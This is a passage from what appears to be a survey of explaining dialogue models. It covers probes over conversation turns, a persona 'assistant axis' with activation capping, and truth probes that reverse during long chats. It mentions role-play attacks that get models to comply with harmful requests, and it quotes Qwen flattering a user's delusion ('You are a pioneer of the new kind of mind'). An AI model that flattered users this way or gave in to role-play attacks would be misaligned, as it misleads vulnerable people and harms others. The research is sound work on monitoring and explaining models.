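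To confirm that the assumed gender caused the answer to mention dresses, we could use the dashboard to set the gender to male and regenerate the answer. But as with the "sport" neuron, removing the gender direction would test the original answer more fairly than pushing the model toward male. Chen and colleagues also assumed that the four attributes are independent inside the model. If they aren't, changing one might change another.

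### Persuasion over several turns

A linear probe takes little time to run once the model has processed a text, so researchers can apply one after every turn. Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana did this for persuasion in *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025). They had GPT-4o write conversations in which one speaker tries to persuade another, and trained probes on the vectors of Llama-3.2-3b with about 100 examples per class. One probe predicts whether the attempt succeeds. Others predict the listener's personality and the persuader's strategy (logic, emotion or credibility).

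In conversations where one person asks another to donate to charity, the success probe was most accurate at turns 8, 10 and 12 of about 20, when people usually say whether they will donate. In conversations written by language models, the probe was most accurate near the end, because the listener tends to stay sceptical until the last turn or two.

More context did not always improve the probe's estimates. In one failed attempt, the estimate fell sharply when the listener said "I just can't see doing that", but rose again during friendly goodbyes. The probe had apparently learned to treat a pleasant tone as agreement. The estimate of a listener's agreeableness also fell when the listener merely asked for clarification. Graphs of such estimates therefore need checking against the transcript, particularly in the closing turns.

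These probes also don't explain the persuader's responses. Llama read conversations that people or other models had written, so its vectors show what a reader could infer from the text. Jaipersaud and colleagues chose this setup for convenience and expect the probes to be most useful on a model that is itself persuading. Even then, a probe for success would describe the outcome of a conversation rather than explain a response. The strategy probe comes closer to explaining a response, but the paper does not test the effect of changing its direction.

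### Drifting away from the assistant

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction that shows how far a chat model is from its usual role. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 240 questions in 275 roles, including consultant, ghost and bard, and also as the ordinary assistant. They averaged each model's vectors over its responses in each role. The axis is the ordinary assistant's average minus the average over all the roles that the model fully adopted. It closely resembles the direction along which the roles differ most from one another.

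The study tested how a model moves along the axis by having three other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed near the assistant end when the conversation was about coding or writing, but moved well away from it when the conversation was about emotional problems or the nature of AI.

The user's latest message mattered most to where a response fell on the axis, although the word "drift" suggests a gradual movement. A numerical summary of that message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the next response's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous response. In one case, Qwen started out playing a criminal and moved back towards the assistant end when the user asked for ordinary explanations. The latest user message is therefore the first place to look for why an assistant has become strange,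 although that message may depend on everything before it.

Lu and colleagues tested the direction by steering. Pushing a model away from the assistant end made it more likely to claim a human name or a birthplace, and pushing it towards that end made it less likely to comply with harmful requests made through role-play. They also used a milder intervention called activation capping. With $v$ for the axis (taken here to have length one) and $\tau$ for a minimum value, they replaced each vector $h$ in several layers by

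$$h - v \cdot \min(v \cdot h - \tau,\; 0)$$

If the vector's position on the axis is 2 below the minimum, this adds $2v$ and brings it up to the minimum. If it is already above the minimum, nothing changes. Capping reduced harmful responses to role-play attacks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four benchmarks.

The researchers also replayed conversations with capping and the same user messages. In one, a user became convinced of having discovered a new theory of AI sentience. The original Qwen told the user, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind," while the capped version hedged and encouraged healthier behaviour. This comes close to explaining a response, because only the intervention and the replies that followed from it differed. It supports the claim that Qwen encouraged the user partly because it was far from its usual role, but it doesn't explain why Qwen chose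 the word "pioneer".

A model's position on the axis doesn't determine how it behaves, either. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but harmful responses were more common after the demon role. The study used simulated users for the long conversations and did not test reasoning models or the most capable systems.

### Directions that change during a conversation

All these methods assume that a direction keeps its meaning from one turn to the next. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption for directions that separate true answers from false ones, mainly on Gemma 3 27B.

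The researchers wrote yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" and gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". A linear probe learned to classify each answer as true or false from the vector at the answer token. Because the researchers supplied both answers, they could see how the model represented an answer it would not have given.

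They summarised the result as a margin. If $\phi(q, a)$ is the probe's score for answer $a$ to question $q$, with $a^+$ for the true answer and $a^-$ for the false one, then

$$\text{margin} = \sum_{q} \big[\phi(q, a^+) - \phi(q, a^-)\big]$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that the true answer to a question scores 2 and the false one −1. The question then adds 3 to the margin. If the scores later change to −1 and 1.5, it adds −2.5. A negative margin means that the probe is systematically wrong.

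The first test used a short prompt in which the user says that today is "opposite day" and asks for the opposite of every real answer, followed by two examples. The probe separated true and false answers cleanly when there was no earlier conversation, but after the examples, false answers to new questions scored higher than true ones. A direction for ethical and unethical answers reversed in the same way.

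The researchers suspected that their probe had found something closer to the answer the model is supposed to give, which is normally the true answer. They therefore trained a new probe on questions both with and without the opposite-day prompt, so that it had to find a direction that separates true from false answers regardless of which the model is supposed to give.

Despite that precaution, the direction reversed in longer conversations. The researchers replayed two existing conversations as though Gemma had taken part. One was a published discussion of a model's consciousness. In the other, the model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The margin stayed roughly the same on general questions but became negative on questions about the topic of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences).

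The model's own answers changed too. The table shows the percentage that matched the researchers' answer key:

| Questions about | No conversation | After opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
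| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

The questions about chakras are the clearer case, because people can dispute whether a language model has experiences. The model went from mostly right to always wrong on these questions, and the probe's direction reversed along with the answers. The probe therefore doesn't help us catch the false answers, because it rates them as true in the same circumstances in which the model gives them.

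Several variations help explain the change:

- **Gemma's own replies:** When the researchers repeated the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let Gemma reply, the margin reversed in much the same way.
- **Two sides of an argument:** In a scripted debate between two copies of a model, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking.
- **Stories:** A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun had very little effect. A story about a conscious language model with Gemma's name had somewhat more, but much less than the conversations.
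- **A correction:** One extra turn, in which the model criticises its earlier statements about chakras, moved the margin part of the way back.

Lampinen and colleagues think these results are better explained by the model adapting to the role it is playing than by a change in its knowledge. The debate is the most direct evidence for this, since a lasting change of belief would not reverse each time the speaker changed. The stories suggest that the subject matter alone isn't enough to produce these results, and that it matters whether the text presents the claims as the model's own.

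The effect was similar but weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change, perhaps because it is worse at using a long context. Qwen3 14B showed the same reversal on opposite day. It was unsuitable for the longer conversations because, even without a conversation, it was right on only 52.2% of the consciousness questions, about chance. Contrast-Consistent Search, a method that finds directions without labels, was even less reliable. In long conversations, it often did worse than chance on general questions as well.

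The effect of steering can also reverse depending on the earlier conversation. With no earlier conversation, steering along a direction found just before the answer made the model more likely to say "Yes". After the chakras conversation, steering in the same direction made it more likely to say "No". The effect was roughly as expected after the consciousness conversation, so steering that works after one long conversation may not work after another.

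The study covers few conversations, because each needs its own set of questions. The main probes read the vector after the answer is in the text, so they cannot show that the direction caused the answer. The steering test used a different position and doesn't settle that question. Asking a question may also change the role the model is playing.

The most troubling result for truth probes trained on single prompts is that they can fail on questions about a conversation's topic while still working on general questions. In the chakras conversation, someone who tested the probe on a few known facts would find it mostly right and could miss that it was wrong about chakras. A useful check needs questions with known answers about the subject under discussion, asked at several points in the conversation. Adding one kind of unusual prompt to the training data, as the researchers did with opposite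 day, is not enough.

The same risk applies to other directions. Chen and colleagues trained their probes on conversations averaging 7.5 turns, which reduces the risk somewhat, but Lu and colleagues derived their axis from answers to single questions. In their replays, capping along that axis still had the intended effect late in a conversation, which is reassuring. Der and colleagues averaged features over turns, and the labels of those features are also supposed to hold throughout. If a feature labelled "false statement" is active in turn 12, we should check what it responds to at that point in the conversation before using it to explain the reply.

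## Why work on dialogue came later

When Saleh and colleagues published their probes of dialogue models in 2020, other researchers had been probing translation models since at least 2017. Other kinds of explanation also took years to reach dialogue:

| Kind of explanation | Other tasks | Dialogue models |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights shown for inspection | 2015 (entailment) | 2019 |
| Attribution by changing the input | 2016 (classification) | 2017 (one example), 2021 (LERG) |
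| Probes | 2017 (translation) | 2020 |
| Collections of written explanations | 2018 (entailment) | 2021 |

An earlier dialogue paper may exist for any of these rows, so the gaps could be shorter. The gap is unusually short, at two years, for models with a readable intermediate choice. Lei and colleagues published their model for selecting words from reviews in 2016, and Xu and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues published dialogue models in 2018.

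Researchers at the time described the subject as neglected, but they defined it differently. Li and colleagues wrote that few works interpreted neural conversation models. They cited one, which they listed elsewhere under question answering. Saleh and colleagues claimed more narrowly that, as far as they knew, everyone who evaluated open-domain dialogue systems had looked only at the generated text and not at the network's internal vectors. Tuan and colleagues wrote that explanation had "seen little attention", but they meant all models that generate sequences, including translation models. None of the three groups counted papers, and people who introduce a new method have a reason to stress how little came before it.

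*A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 50 papers from seven years of the main conferences. It lists chatbots first among the everyday systems that people may stop trusting. But the most common topic was question answering, with nine papers, and dialogue was not in the top three. The 50 papers could still include several on dialogue. The counts also don't account for the size of each field. If far more people worked on question answering, they would publish more explanations even if they were no keener to explain their models.

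The evidence about data is clearer. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) lists 65 datasets that contain human explanations, for tasks ranging from fact-checking to playing arcade games. None of the tasks is choosing or generating a reply in a conversation. The closest is CoQA, in which people ask a series of questions about a passage and the explanation is the part of the passage that supports each answer.

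The largest survey, *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (Calderon and Reichart, 2024), used a language model to select about 2,000 relevant papers from more than 14,000. It sorts them by research field and type of method but doesn't separate dialogue from other tasks, so it doesn't help establish whether work on dialogue came later. The evidence for a lag is good for annotated data, but for methods it consists mostly of publication dates and researchers' statements.

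### A dialogue model explained in 2017

The enormous number of possible responses does not seem enough to explain the delay, though Tuan and colleagues name it as one of the main difficulties. A translation model can also produce any sentence, and *A causal framework for explaining the predictions of black-box sequence-to-sequence models* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2017) attributed translations to input words four years before LERG.

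Their method starts by generating variants of the input sentence. A network compresses the sentence into a vector, adds noise and turns the result back into text. "Students said they looked forward to his class" becomes, for example, "Some students said they really went to his class." The model under study translates every variant. For each word $y_j$ of the original translation, a logistic regression then predicts whether the word still occurs in a new translation $\tilde y$:

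$$P(y_j \in \tilde y \mid \tilde x) = \sigma\big(\theta_j^\top \phi(\tilde x)\big)$$

Here $\phi(\tilde x)$ records which input words remain in the variant $\tilde x$, and $\sigma$ turns the weighted sum into a probability. The weight $\theta_{ij}$ measures how much input word $i$ matters to output word $j$. A last step groups strongly linked words, because a full grid of weights is hard to read.

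Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's method only checks whether a word occurs again, so it doesn't need a list of possible outputs or their probabilities. They used it to explain three translators, one of whom was a person.

They also tested it on a shortcut they had planted. They took about 6,000 French sentences in the informal register, put "However" in front of the English versions, and mixed these pairs with a million others that had no "however" on the English side. The model trained on this data translated "However, you might think this is good" with the informal "tu", and the method linked "tu" to "However" instead of to "you". When the researchers removed "However", the translation became formal, which confirmed the explanation.

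Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola then applied the method to a dialogue model. They trained a small recurrent network with attention on about 14 million two-line exchanges from film subtitles. It replied "I don't know" to "What do you mean it doesn't matter?" Only "What" and "you" had much influence on the reply, though it sounds as if the model had followed the question. They concluded that the model had probably memorised a link between question words and replies, and its attention weights showed the same pattern.

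The size of the output space did not stop researchers from explaining a response in 2017. Retrieval models, which choose from a fixed list, also suggest that it was not the main obstacle. If it had been, researchers should have explained those models first, but Li and colleagues' model and RAP-Net both date from 2019, after the first work on generators.

### No answer key

Tuan and colleagues give another reason why translation is easier. Almost every word of a translation corresponds to some word of the original. The reply "Good. Thank you for asking" has no such word-by-word match with "How are you today?", even though "good" answers "how are you".

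Word alignment is mainly useful for checking explanations, so its absence in dialogue makes them hard to check but not hard to produce. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola first tried their method on a pronouncing dictionary, where they could label by hand which letters of a word produce which sounds. On 100 entries, the method's error rate was about ten percentage points higher than that of a specialised alignment program trained on the entire dictionary. They had no such labels for the dialogue model and could only compare the explanation with attention weights, whose own value as an explanation is disputed.

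The lack of word alignment can't be the whole reason for the lag, though. The label "negative" doesn't correspond to any particular word of a film review either, yet researchers explained sentiment classifiers early on. In one of Wiegreffe and Marasović's examples, the reviewer calls a film "extraordinarily horrendous", and readers would agree on which words matter. When people agree on the relevant words, an explanation can be checked against those words without an alignment.

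They are less likely to agree when many replies are acceptable. In *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) give the example of two friends making plans for the evening. One suggests a film, and the other could decline and ask for something more active, or agree and mention a new film about Turing. Both replies are reasonable, but they have opposite meanings and share no words. Two good translations of a sentence may also differ in wording, but they must mean the same thing.

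This difference affects the explanations. A slightly reworded question might make the film-subtitle model reply "No idea" instead of "I don't know". Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's method would then treat the reworded part as a strong influence because all three words of the original reply have disappeared, even though both replies mean the same thing. In translation, the wording can vary less because the meaning is fixed. This seems to be the most serious difference between dialogue and the tasks that researchers explained first. LERG avoids the problem by explaining a fixed human reply.

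But dialogue had all these features in 2015 and still had them in 2021. They may have made the work harder, but to explain when it began, we need something that changed between those years.

### Explanations written by people

One change was that human explanations became available for dialogue. There were none in 2018, when e-SNLI appeared, but by 2021 Zhou, Jandaghi and colleagues had a small set of approved ones.

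Most explanation research at the time didn't use such data, however. Of the 50 papers that Danilevsky and colleagues reviewed, 32 evaluated their explanations informally or not at all, and only 12 compared them with a correct answer. Dialogue researchers could also have worked without it. The perturbation study that Sankar and colleagues published in 2019 required only a trained model and some conversations, both available since 2015, so something other than a lack of data must have delayed it.

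Missing data better explains why written reasons came late to dialogue, because a model that writes them usually learns from examples. But the data could also be missing because of a lack of interest, since nobody pays crowdworkers to write explanations that no one plans to use. Dialogue is also an awkward fit for the usual way of collecting explanations. According to Wiegreffe and Marasović, the explanations in these datasets are reasons why an input has a particular label. A reply isn't a label. Zhou, Jandaghi and colleagues tried asking people to explain replies, but gave up because the quality varied too much.

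### Scores that did not track quality

Dialogue researchers also lacked something more basic, an automatic way to measure whether a response was good. Many had borrowed scores from translation and summarisation that count the words a response shares with one human reply. Liu and colleagues tested whether such scores agree with people's judgement.

They took 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from the Ubuntu chat logs, with five responses to each. One response was a random remark, three came from different models and one came from a person. Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated the responses from 1 to 5, and the researchers excluded two of them because they agreed too little with the rest. The table shows rank correlations with the human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none:

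| Score | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 (shared words and word pairs) | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-4 (shared sequences of up to four words) | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| METEOR (also counts synonyms) | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE (longest shared sequence) | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Similarity of averaged word vectors | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| One half of the volunteers against the other half | 0.95 | 0.96 |

With 100 responses per dataset, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.1, so none of the automatic scores has a correlation on Ubuntu that clearly differs from zero. This result is worse than it looks because the responses ranged from random to human-written, and a wide range of quality makes agreement easier. On Twitter, the correlation for the best score, BLEU-2, fell from 0.36 to 0.20 when the researchers removed punctuation and common words such as "the".

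The score based on averaged word vectors was unrelated to what people thought of a response, but it could still look convincing. On Ubuntu, a dual encoder scored 0.650 and a simple word-matching program scored 0.571, with margins of error of only 0.003. Anyone who saw only those figures would have concluded that the dual encoder gave better responses.

Liu and colleagues called for new metrics, and much work followed. *On the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems with Next Utterance Classification* (2016) starts from the same weak correlations and considers a task in which the model has to recognise the next utterance. According to Saleh and colleagues, by 2019 researchers were also measuring the sentiment of conversations models had with themselves, or using an entailment classifier to check whether a response contradicts the user.

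This plausibly took effort away from explanation, and the dates fit, but no one has recorded how dialogue researchers spent their time. There are two reasons to doubt that the effect was large. First, a study like Sankar and colleagues' can rely on the change in perplexity, without judging whether a response is good. Second, Saleh and colleagues presented their probes partly as an answer to the weakness of existing evaluation, so in their case bad metrics led to work on the inside of the model.

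### Models too weak to explain

Perhaps early dialogue models were not worth explaining. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola headed their dialogue experiment "A (mediocre) dialogue system". They deliberately made the model mediocre by using only two layers and not tuning it, and most of its replies were "yes", "no" or a placeholder for an unknown word.

But the researchers chose this model to show what an explanation reveals about a flawed system. A few of its replies were good. For instance, when someone offered two people a cocktail, it answered "No, thanks." They point out that a person who saw only such replies might think the model much better than it was. Saleh and colleagues were also interested in failures, such as a bot that says it is from South America when asked what it does for a living. Both groups saw the models' weakness as a reason to examine how they worked.

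Retrieval models are another problem for this theory, because they were good enough for real products and yet hardly anyone explained them. In 2019, Li and colleagues wrote that generative models were too unreliable for wide use in industry, because they made grammatical mistakes, became incoherent and sometimes produced offensive replies. Retrieval models were simpler and more dependable, and companies used them to suggest replies from lists of tens of thousands.

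The theory fits attribution in generators better. DialoGPT appeared in 2019, and two years later Tuan and colleagues used it as one of the models for testing LERG. A word-by-word method can find little in a model that responds to little more than "What" and "you", so it becomes more useful when models use more of the message. Still, the rise in explanations of dialogue may have had little to do with dialogue, because interest in explaining all kinds of language models was growing in the same years.

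Explanations of dialogue were probably harder to produce and check because a message can have many acceptable replies, and better generators probably made attribution more worthwhile from about 2019. Both reasons are guesses based on a handful of papers, so few that one group's choice of topic could move a date by several years.

### Chat assistants, but mostly single prompts

The leading language models are now chat assistants, so explaining an assistant's answer means explaining a dialogue model's response. One could therefore argue that work on dialogue is now ahead. Question answering, once the more advanced field, has become one of the things people use chat assistants for. Calderon and Reichart found that the number of interpretability papers doubled after large language models arrived, and much of that work is about models of this kind.

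Some of the newer research is also about conversation itself. In 2019, researchers asked whether a two-layer network used the earlier turns at all. Since then, Chen, Wu and colleagues have shown users what an assistant assumes about them as they chat, and Lu and colleagues have tracked how far a model moves from its usual role over 15 turns. Tokengeist traces a statement back through a whole conversation. The older work on question answering and entailment has no similar studies because its inputs had no turns.

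The opposing view is that the models have changed more than the inputs. An assistant that receives one question and gives one answer is much like a question-answering system. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, has 15 chapters and about 130 pages of main text. None of its headings mentions dialogue, conversations or turns. One chapter covers how models change during training, but no heading refers to how a model's representations change during a conversation. Three chapters return to the same case study, the induction head, which is an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. The survey's short history of language model research adds studies of how a model identifies the recipient in a sentence and how it does addition. All of these can be studied in a single short text.

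Headings are a crude measure, because a section on steering may well describe experiments on long conversations without mentioning them in its heading. A proper count would have to check the inputs used in each experiment. But work on attribution shows a similar imbalance. Monteiro Paes and colleagues, Nguyen, and Luss and colleagues all ran their main tests on single inputs. Tang and colleagues, who built Tokengeist, were unusual in testing their method on hundreds of conversations.

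Findings from single prompts don't always carry over to longer conversations. Lampinen and colleagues found that a direction in a model's internal representations that separated true answers from false ones could reverse after a long exchange. Researchers who test mostly on single prompts would miss such failures.

The explanations researchers study also differ from the ones other people use. Calderon and Reichart found that explanations of a model's internal components are rare outside natural language processing, while nearly half of the recent papers from other fields use explanations written in ordinary language. Their data end in 2024, so the balance may have shifted. But much of the progress on longer conversations concerns probes, directions and features inside the model. A doctor or social scientist who asks an assistant for its reasons still gets a written answer, which may not accurately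 describe how the model produced its response.

Work on explaining retrieval models has clearly lagged. Generators have largely overcome the faults that Li and colleagues listed, and researchers have shifted their attention to them. Work on explaining dual encoders continues, but the main methods for scoring pairs of words were tested on sentences with similar meanings, not on replies. A company that still suggests replies from a fixed list can look at attention weights, as it could in 2019, or try a newer method without knowing how well it works on conversations.
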